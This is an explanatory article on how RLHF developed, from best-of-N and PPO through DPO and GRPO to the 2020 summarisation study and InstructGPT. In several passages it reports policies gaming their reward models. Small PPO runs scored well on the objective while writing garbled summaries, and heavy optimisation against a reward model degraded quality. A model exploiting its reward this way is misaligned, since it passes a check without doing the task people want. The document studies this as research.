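which gives 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 5.2 nats for N = 512. *Information Theoretic Guarantees* contains a short derivation, and the idea behind it is to describe each response by its rank. Let u be the probability that a random response from the starting model scores lower than the given one. For a single random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N responses, u has density N·u^(N−1), which piles up near 1. The KL divergence between the two distributions is then, as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows,

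$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. It is close to exact when the N responses are unlikely to include duplicates, as with most long texts, but it can be far too high for short answers. If a model can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with N.

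They also showed that the best of N responses, judged by the reward model's own scores, beats a single fresh response at most N/(N+1) of the time. This limit is already 89% for N = 8, so more samples can add little to the win rate. More samples can still raise the score itself, but each additional nat of divergence requires about 2.7 times as many.

Stiennon and colleagues tried best-of-N with N up to 2,048, which gives a KL divergence of 6.6 nats from the starting model. When best-of-N and PPO reached the same average score, labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy had moved further from the starting model. The two methods can therefore produce different amounts of improvement at the same KL divergence.

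### Reproducing the 2020 study

The equations leave out many of the choices needed to write a working program. Huang and colleagues rebuilt the summarisation pipeline from scratch with Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and documented more than 20 such choices. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each four times with different random seeds. As in the original study, larger models gave better results. GPT-3.5, used in place of human judges, picked the summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model over those written by the Reddit users almost 80% of the time.

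Several of the details concern the special token that marks the end of a text. A summary without this token has no meaningful score, so Huang and colleagues gave such summaries a fixed reward of −1, which teaches the policy to finish within the length limit. They believe the OpenAI team did the same. Many programs also use the end token as padding, which fills out short texts so that all have the same length. Supervised fine-tuning ignores padding, so a model trained this way never learns to stop.

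Dropout, a common technique, switches off random parts of a network during training, so the same policy gives the same token a slightly different probability each time. PPO's ratio ρ_t should be exactly 1 before the first update, but dropout makes it vary at random. Dropout also makes the KL penalty unreliable. Huang and colleagues therefore turned it off.

They justify these choices mostly by explaining how the algorithm works. They did directly compare training with and without reward whitening, an optional step that rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread. Whitening led to shorter summaries that GPT-3.5 preferred less often, but the difference in preference largely disappeared when they compared summaries of similar length.

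Two of the runs with the smallest model succeeded by the training objective but produced poor summaries. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats, which brought penalties of roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points, but the reward model's scores rose by more than that. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the output consisted of sentences with no spaces between the words. The reward model was probably part of the problem, since reward models of this size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes.

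### Simpler methods and current practice

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. It relies on the rearranged formula above, which expresses the score through the ideal policy. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels, and the loss becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

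DPO's loss is the reward model's loss with β times the log ratio in place of the score. Developers can train the policy directly on stored comparisons, without generating new text. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO.

The policy's log ratios also work as a reward model, but apparently not a very good one. Huang and colleagues found that the log ratios predicted labellers' choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model at all three model sizes. One explanation they suggest is that an ordinary reward model can widen a score gap by changing a single output, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. At β = 0.05, a gap of 1 requires the odds to shift by the same factor of 485 million.

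Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024, keeps the reward but drops the value function. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the group's average score serves as the expectation. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) gives the advantage of response i as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{spread}(r)}$$

where the spread is the standard deviation of the group's scores, with a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero. Four responses with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 get advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so "Japan" no longer gets more blame than the correct words around it, and only repeated sampling can separate them. Dividing by the spread also means that scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 produce almost the same advantages as the scores above. When a group's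 responses are nearly equal in quality, GRPO can therefore amplify noise in the reward model.

Developers accept these drawbacks because training a value function takes a lot of compute and can be unstable, as *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) notes. By 2026, PPO and GRPO were the main reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, according to *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026). *WildTrace* (2026) describes typical training recipes as combining supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

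A learned score is often only one part of the training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model in eight stages. The earlier stages covered skills such as reasoning, coding and web search, with rewards largely from automatic checks. Only the final stage used a Bradley–Terry reward model, together with GRPO and a penalty for long responses. The team put this stage last because they considered the reward model's score the easiest to exploit and wanted to limit the policy's exposure to it. The stage raised the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model, as judged by another language model, from 83% to 89% on hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing.

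Other developers add a reward model's score to the results of automatic checks. *FLOORA* (2026), which describes a model for architectural design, does this in a single GRPO run. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training with a version of GRPO that used no reward model, because a program could check the answer to every training prompt.

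## What did the summarisation experiments of 2020 find?

The 2019 attempt to train summarisers on human judgments produced models that copied whole sentences, probably because labellers rewarded copying. Stiennon and colleagues used much the same method, but with larger models (1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters), and they put far more work into the labels.

### Data and labelling

The posts came from TL;DR, a collection of about 3 million Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary. The researchers removed duplicates, posts longer than 512 tokens and posts from forums that a general reader would struggle to follow. They also kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so that a model could not do better simply by writing a longer summary that covered more. That left 123,169 posts, and they held back about 5% for testing. Roughly two thirds of the posts concern relationships,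 which is a narrow subject for a study of summarisation in general.

The experiments used Reddit posts instead of the more usual CNN and Daily Mail news articles because copying the first three sentences of a news article already makes a very good summary. The same method works badly on Reddit posts.

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors to label the summaries and paid them by the hour rather than per summary. Before that, the researchers had compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early labellers and written instructions. The instructions define a good summary as a shorter text that has the essence of the original, and they put essence, clarity and accuracy above conciseness and style. New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. After judging some of these, they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why.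 Only labellers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.

Labellers read the two summaries before they read the post, and wrote down what they took each one to mean. This brought out ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. They then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers check labellers against each other and show them where they differed. Labellers could also ask questions in a chat room. The researchers held office hours and occasional video calls, and dismissed the labellers who performed worst.

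The dataset contained 64,832 comparisons between summaries, most of them judged by only one person each. About 28,000 included the Reddit user's own summary, and just under a quarter of all comparisons included one from a policy already trained with PPO. Reward models trained without the low-confidence comparisons were less accurate, and leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

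One of the published comparisons shows why careful people still disagree. A woman writes to a wedding-planning forum a few days before she goes to look at dresses. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid of breaking down over it in front of her future mother-in-law, who might take offence. She also can't get her bridal party organised. Summary A begins "I'm having doubts about whether or not to try on wedding dresses", then mentions the trouble with the bridal party. Summary B is a single sentence that mentions only her fear of turning into a "blubbering baby" and offending her mother-in-law.

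Summary A covers both problems but gets the first one wrong, since she doesn't say she has doubts about trying on dresses. Summary B is accurate but leaves out the bridal party and doesn't explain why she might cry. Four labellers chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this example from ten on which labellers had split, so it is harder than most, but a typical comparison in the training data has only one person's vote. Labellers also recorded how confident they were, but the reward model learned only from which summary they chose.

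### Did people prefer the new summaries?

In the main test, labellers compared each model's summary of an unseen post with the one the Reddit user had written. They preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a supervised model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the Reddit users, and about 70% for the larger model trained with feedback.

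Some of that was length. Labellers tended to like longer summaries, and according to OpenAI the policies ended up writing as much as the limit allowed. To estimate the effect, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labellers' choices, using only which models had written the two summaries and how long the summaries were. In symbols, it amounts to

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma\big(a_i - a_j + c\,\log(L_i/L_j)\big)$$

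where a is a quality score for each model, L is the length of a summary and c is the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and leaves the preference due to everything else. For the larger feedback model, this lowered the figure from 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between that model and a supervised model of the same size.

The formula assumes that extra length helps every model equally, which is doubtful. In the team's own ratings of news summaries, an extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of 0.14 to 1.28 points on a seven-point scale, depending on who or what wrote the summary. But the researchers also plotted quality directly against length, and the larger feedback model scored higher than the supervised one at every length.

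Another small unfairness was that the supervised baselines, for historical reasons, stored their weights at lower numerical precision. The researchers forgot to correct this before the human evaluation. They estimate that correcting it would have helped the baselines less than a 20% increase in model size, an effect far too small to explain the results.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A summary could get at most 5 for accuracy if it made any claim, however small, that was not in the post. The feedback models beat the supervised ones on all four measures, most clearly on coverage. The larger feedback model got a perfect overall rating for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit users.

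That 23% makes the headline result less impressive. Reddit users write these summaries quickly and for free, so beating them is far from matching a good human writer, and OpenAI said so at the time.

In one rated example, a woman with two jobs forgot to tell one boss about her hours at the other, and so got no shifts that week. The supervised model incorrectly wrote that she had been scheduled for the wrong week, and its summary got an overall rating of 3. The feedback model of the same size got the facts right and scored 5. The woman's own summary, which also mentioned that she wanted to apologise to an intimidating boss, scored 6.

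The copying seen in 2019 did not return. The researchers measured what share of a summary's word pairs appear in the same order in the post. The share was 46% for the larger feedback model and 49% for its supervised counterpart. The smaller feedback model copied slightly more than its counterpart, at 53% against 49%. These results fit the suspicion that the earlier labels had caused the copying, although the models and the training method had also changed.

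### From Reddit to news

The team then had the Reddit-trained models summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
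| The news sites' own highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B Google model, supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Human feedback on summaries of Reddit posts made the model much better at summarising news, and brought its performance close to that of a model trained on news summaries. The Reddit-trained model had therefore learned something about summarising that was not specific to Reddit.

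OpenAI went further and said that, at equal lengths, the feedback model's summaries rated higher than the highlights, the collection's human-written references. This claim is less secure because the model's summaries varied little in length. Their standard deviation was only about 30 characters, so a summary as long as the average highlight would be more than four standard deviations above the model's average. Nobody knows whether the model could have used the extra space as well as it used the first 175 characters.

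The highlights were also a poor standard, so coming close to them in quality is a modest achievement. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 143 articles and found 20 where labellers had rated the first three sentences at least three points above the highlights. In 13 of the 20, the highlights left out a key point, often because their writers assumed the reader had seen the headline. In 10, they contained information that was not in the article. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, later had crowd workers rate the same kind of highlights, and most automatic systems scored higher.

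### What had the reward model learned?

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. For a team that pays people by the hour to compare summaries, using a larger model may therefore be a cheaper way to improve accuracy than collecting more comparisons.

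Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they rebuilt the study with open models. Their reward models averaged 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% accuracy with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, a gain of roughly 2 points per doubling in size. The largest model's accuracy ranged from 63% to 77% between batches of comparisons, which came from many different pairs of summarisers.

Overall accuracy gives little idea of which features of a summary raise or lower its score. To find out, the 2020 team built pairs in which one summary was meant to be clearly better and counted how often the reward model scored it higher.

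| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved by a labeller's edit | Before the edit | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| Original | Roles of the people swapped | 92.9% | 97.2% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | Title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Summary of an embarrassing story | Same, plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

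The results in the first two rows are impressive. A separate group of labellers, who didn't know which summary someone had edited, chose the improved one 84.1% of the time, only slightly more often than the larger reward model did. Swapping who did what to whom in a summary leaves almost all the words in place, so a formula that counts shared words would barely change its score, yet the reward model nearly always scored the original higher.

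Changing a single word could also change the score. In a summary about an old crush, correcting "don't" to "still", so that the writer still likes the girl, raised the score by 0.64. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that increase means that 65% of people are predicted to prefer the corrected version. Corrections did not always raise the score, and one to a summary about a smashed phone lowered it by 0.64.

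The clearest weakness was a bias towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, whereas people chose it 76.4% of the time. (An appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%.) When the improvement made the summary longer, both rates were about 89%. People were also less likely to choose an improvement that shortened the text, so the network probably learned some of this bias from their labels and then exaggerated it.

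The training data probably also explain the bottom row of the table, which uses posts from a forum where people tell stories about their own blunders rather than ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored a summary higher about two-thirds of the time when "What should I do?" was added to the end. Most of the training posts are about relationships, and many of them end by asking for advice. The larger model was more accurate on average and mostly avoided this mistake, but it was much worse than the smaller one at penalising a title that appeared twice.

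### Was it better than ROUGE?

The obvious baseline for the reward model was ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written reference. The researchers took pairs of summaries that the same model had written for the same text and checked how often each measure picked the one a labeller preferred. They also tested two crude rules, choosing the longer summary and choosing the one that copied more, and the probability that a supervised model assigned to each summary.

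| Measure | Pairs from the 1.3B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7B feedback model | Pairs on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| More copying | 58.0% | 56.4% | 52.7% | 49.6% |
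| Probability under the 6.7B supervised model | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% | 47.6% |

Random guessing would match human preferences 50% of the time. ROUGE's agreement fell from about 57% to chance on summaries from the model trained on human feedback, so it could not tell good summaries from slightly better ones. Both reward models stayed above chance.

ROUGE's accuracy fell partly because two good summaries by the same model are hard to tell apart. Labellers agreed with each other on only about 60% of these pairs. The larger reward model also lost about 8 points, though it started from a much higher accuracy than ROUGE.

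The reward models' results are least impressive on news articles. Always choosing the longer summary matched labellers' preferences 62.4% of the time, only 4 points less than the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model does carry over to news, but it is known to favour longer summaries, so part of its agreement with labellers may come from length alone.

A reward has to predict people's choices and also remain reliable when a policy is optimised against it. The team tested this with best-of-N sampling, using either ROUGE or a reward model to choose among summaries from the smaller supervised model. Labellers' preference for the summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped rising sooner, and at a much lower level, than their preference for those chosen by a reward model. Heavy optimisation against a reward model also made summaries worse eventually. People preferred the policies trained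 with feedback to the supervised models, even though those policies had slightly lower ROUGE scores on Reddit.

Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that ROUGE was too weak a baseline. Researchers had already developed metrics that compare meaning instead of shared words, and some had used them as rewards for reinforcement learning. The 2020 study tested none of these, nor did it test its reward models on existing collections of human judgments. The objection is fair, and it means that the advantage of a learned reward over the best formula available in 2020 is unknown. It does not affect the comparison with the supervised models, because people judged those summaries directly.

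### The comparison nobody could afford

The team judged it too expensive to have labellers spend as much time writing careful summaries as they had spent giving feedback, so it compared the models trained on that feedback with models trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries.

This is the largest gap in the study, because the feedback models differed from the supervised ones both in their training method and in the thousands of hours of skilled human work behind them. The 61% and 43% figures don't show how much each difference contributed. Zhang and colleagues' work suggests how many summaries those hours might have produced instead. The freelance writers they hired needed 12 to 15 minutes to summarise a news article. At that pace, each thousand hours yields 4,000 to 5,000 professional summaries, and Reddit posts are shorter than news articles.

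Some evidence suggests that better examples would have helped the supervised models. Zhang and colleagues tested an instruction-following model from OpenAI on BBC articles. When the prompt contained only an instruction, the model's summaries were faithful to the article 97% of the time. When it also contained five of the dataset's poor reference summaries as examples, that fell to 77%. If five poor examples can reduce faithfulness this much, training on a hundred thousand hasty Reddit summaries may have held the supervised models back considerably.

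Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, come closest to the missing experiment. They fixed the total number of training examples, at values from 100 to 20,000, and varied the split between demonstrations and comparisons. One of their four tasks used the Reddit data from 2020. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters by supervised fine-tuning, then by DPO, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

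Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, it was better to spend most of the money on comparisons. On summarisation, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. The main experiments treat a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive. This may be roughly right, since the researchers cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison.

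That result favours the 2020 approach, but it leaves a gap in the evidence. The demonstrations were again the Reddit users' own summaries, so the experiment shows only that adding comparisons helps more than adding mediocre examples. The experiment also used GPT-4o as the judge instead of people.

Another reason to think that training on comparisons could work better than training on even excellent demonstrations is that people do not always write what they like to read. One of Zhang and colleagues' freelancers, who wrote summaries largely in their own words, later returned as a judge and preferred the model's summaries, which copied much more, 57% of the time. This is only one person, but if the pattern is common, a model trained on readers' choices can learn something that a model trained to imitate good writers will miss. Stiennon and colleagues argued, more practically, that judging may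 be the only thing people can do in quantity on tasks where a good demonstration takes rare skill or a very long time.

### Summarisation since 2020

Within a few years, models built specially for summarisation had lost their lead to general ones. Zhang and colleagues compared summaries of about 50 words by OpenAI's largest instruction-tuned model with ones by freelancers they had hired, and judges split evenly between the two. Size again mattered less than training. Given only an instruction, a tuned model with 350 million parameters wrote more coherent and relevant summaries than the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. It is unclear how much of this came from human feedback, because exactly how those models were trained was not public.

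At least on this task, a language model's labels could replace human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had Google's PaLM 2 compare the Reddit summaries in place of people and trained a reward model on its choices. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy to a supervised model 71% of the time, against 73% for a policy trained on the original human labels, and the two policies tied when compared directly. The researchers estimated that the machine's labels cost less than a tenth as much. When they instead left out the reward model and had a small version of PaLM 2 rate each summary from 1 to 10 during training, the resulting policy beat the supervised model 74% of the time.

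Fact-checking has been harder to delegate to language models. Gehrmann asked several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether summaries were supported by their source articles. Their answers correlated with human judgments at 0.42 to 0.50, while an older, smaller model trained specifically on such judgments reached 0.59. Gehrmann allows that quirks in the human labels may account for part of the difference.

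More recent work on summarisation tends to use DPO or to combine several imperfect measures of factual accuracy, as *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) describes. However, *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) reports still using the original recipe, a reward model and PPO, to train a summariser of Norwegian news. The reward included a measure of similarity in meaning, and the training articles were translated from the CNN and Daily Mail collection.

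## How was the method extended to following instructions in general?

The summarisation labellers of 2020 judged one kind of task and could check every summary against the post it described. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that would do whatever a user asked, from writing a story about a bear at the beach to extracting the place names from a news article. No single definition of quality fits both tasks, because the model should invent details for the story but list only places that the article names.

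Labellers also had to guess what the user wanted. Some prompts are plain instructions, such as a request for a story about a wise frog. Others contain two finished frog stories, where the user presumably wants another, or just the opening of one, where the user presumably wants the rest. The researchers told labellers to infer the intention and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. In the test set, labellers marked the intention as unclear for 7.9% of prompts. They could not ask the user or see where the response would appear, so a wrong guess went into the data as an ordinary preference.

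The team wanted responses to be helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty depends on whether a model's statements match its beliefs, but nobody could read those beliefs, so the team measured whether the statements were true instead. Labellers at first marked whether responses were "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how people might use the text. The team instead had them answer narrower questions, such as whether a response denigrates a protected group or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant to give.

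### Prompts and labellers

Most prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, the service through which outside developers use its models. Customers typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying the models, where OpenAI notified them that it could train on what they wrote. The team removed near-duplicates and kept at most 200 prompts per customer. It also put all of each customer's prompts into either the training, validation or test set, so the test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not used in training.

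About 46% of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas and 8% were chat. Summarisation, the only subject of the 2020 study, made up 4%.

Few people sent instructions to GPT-3, which did not reliably follow them, so labellers wrote the first prompts themselves. OpenAI trained a supervised model on the labellers' demonstrations and released it as a beta in early 2021. The prompts that customers sent to this model then became the main source of instructions.

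| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labellers | From customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration of a good response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The count in the first row is higher than the number of separate demonstrations, because labellers often wrote one instruction with several example questions and answers, and the team turned each set into several training examples by hiding a different answer each time. The demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens for labellers' own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

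The researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to do the labelling. Some customers' prompts touched on sensitive subjects, so the researchers screened applicants for how well they handled these. They checked whether applicants agreed with them on which passages were sensitive and how to rank responses, and they graded the applicants' own answers to difficult prompts. As in 2020, most comparisons had only one labeller each.

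### One reward model for three policies

The team trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all from versions of GPT-3, and used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. A larger reward model might have predicted labellers' choices somewhat better, but training one was unstable and took more compute. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models led to policies as good as larger ones did. Using a single reward model also made policies of different sizes easier to compare, because all of them were trained to raise the same score.

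Each policy generated 256,000 responses during reinforcement learning, so each prompt came up about eight times. For the largest policy, this stage used about 1.6% as much computation as training GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues that, with so little computation, the procedure has a limited capacity to teach new abilities and mostly "unlocks" ones that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts.

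The reward model was useful outside reinforcement learning too. The supervised models did best on the usual measure, loss on held-back demonstrations, after one pass through the data. Their reward model scores and human ratings kept improving after that, so the team trained them for 16 passes and used the reward model to choose which version to keep. Two of the researchers also each spent an hour looking for text to put in front of a user's request that would get GPT-3 to follow it. The text whose responses got the highest reward model scores was used for the "prompted" GPT-3 in the experiments.

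### Did people prefer InstructGPT?

Labellers preferred responses from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 85% of the time over those from GPT-3, and 71% of the time over those from the prompted GPT-3. They even preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times its size.

That last result is easier to understand given how GPT-3 responded to instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-3 was told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it responded with a list of similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back. A small model that attempts the task can easily beat a large one that doesn't, even if it has learned much less. The 71% is a better measure of the improvement because the prompted GPT-3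 was more likely to attempt the task.

The test prompts may also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an earlier version. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts customers had written for GPT-3 and got much the same results.

The reward model's contribution to the improvement is harder to determine. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won 73% of its comparisons with a supervised model of the same size, but the two models also differed in their training prompts. Only 11% of the supervised model's training prompts came from customers, whereas all the prompts used in reinforcement learning did, as did the test prompts. InstructGPT had therefore received much more training on the kind of request used in the test. As in the summarisation study, the team did not test what labellers would have achieved by spending the same amount of time on more demonstrations.

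### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

For some customers' tasks, such as summarisation, the response should use only information in the prompt. On these closed tasks, GPT-3 invented content in 41% of its responses and InstructGPT in 21%. OpenAI's announcement of the models combines the results for all model sizes and gives a slightly lower figure for InstructGPT. It also includes results for the supervised models.

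| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content on closed tasks | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA | 22% | 21% | 41% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |

The supervised models made things up the least, so the whole reduction came from imitating demonstrations, and reinforcement learning then reversed part of it. One possible reason is that the demonstrations were very short, so a model that imitates them has few opportunities to make things up.

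TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many about popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. InstructGPT's apparent doubling should be treated with some caution, because Ouyang and colleagues credit two of the benchmark's creators with pointing out that its automatic scoring exaggerated the gains. They describe the improvement found by human judges as "small but significant".

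For toxicity, the team had the models continue 5,000 passages, many of them already offensive, and scored the results with Perspective, an automatic detector. These are the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, where higher means more toxic:

| Instruction before the passage | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
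| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

Without instructions about tone, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. It followed such instructions more closely, so it was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be offensive.

Bias did not improve. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, for example a mechanic telling a customer that "he" or "she" had finished the repair. They turned a model's probabilities for the two sentences into shares p and 1 − p and calculated the entropy

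$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 if the model treats the sentences as equally likely and 0 if it is certain of one. On the pairs about gender and occupation, the largest GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737, which is about what a 79–21 split would give. On a second set, which covers race and other characteristics, an instruction to be respectful lowered InstructGPT's entropy from 0.41 to 0.24, closer to a 96–4 split. By this measure the instruction increased the bias, but entropy does not show which sentence the model favours. A model that was certain of the less stereotyped sentence every time would also score 0. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that instructions simply made the model more certain in general.

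The models also made obvious mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories. The researchers think this happened because few training prompts contained a false premise. InstructGPT could often answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in other languages, though at least 96% of the training data was in English. It wasn't fully reliable, and answered a Swedish request for a frog story mostly in English.

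### Would public datasets have been enough?

Other researchers had already trained models to follow instructions without collecting new human judgments. FLAN and T0 are collections of existing public datasets for tasks such as classification, question answering and translation, with a written instruction added to each task. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and again used the reward model to choose the best version.

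Labellers rated the resulting FLAN and T0 models about as highly as the prompted GPT-3. The FLAN model won 30% of comparisons with the supervised model, which was trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations, and the T0 model won 27%. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

The researchers explain this mainly by the choice of tasks. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The supervised model also beat FLAN and T0, so human demonstrations of the right kind of task were enough to win even with far fewer examples and no reward model. The comparison favours OpenAI's models, because the test used requests from its own customers. FLAN and T0 would have done better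 on a test of academic tasks.

### The alignment tax

Training on customers' requests also made the models worse at other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and worried that developers might avoid a safer model if it was less capable. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four standard benchmarks, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
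|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the repair. During reinforcement learning, the team kept training the policy to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. This adds one term to the usual objective of score minus KL penalty:

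$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

where z is a piece of the original training text and γ sets the weight of the new term. The team used γ = 27.8 and eight pieces of text for every response that the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. They call this version PPO-ptx, and it is the one that the name InstructGPT normally refers to. Labellers liked its responses about as much as those from plain PPO.

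The researchers tried a seemingly simpler solution on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a stronger KL penalty, which also holds the policy close to its starting point. They used GPT-3 itself as the frozen copy. Even when they made β 100 times larger, the benchmark scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely explanation is that the KL penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly limit how the policy changes on French sentences or encyclopaedia passages. The added text covers a much wider range.

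The fix was only partial. Without worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 with plain PPO, and the fix raised it only to 15.2. When the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long, its SQuAD and DROP scores again fell slightly below GPT-3's.

Pretraining text also contains the habits that human feedback is supposed to remove, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that mixing it in could make some of them more likely. TruthfulQA results offer some evidence of this. InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 only at the 1.3-billion-parameter size. By the automatic scoring, that model gave truthful and informative answers 29% of the time in the standard question-and-answer format, compared with 52% for plain PPO at the same size. At the largest size, InstructGPT scored 69%, compared with 75% for plain PPO.

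### Helpfulness in training, truth and safety in testing

The researchers told labellers producing the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers reversed the order because truthfulness and harmlessness are what they "really care about".

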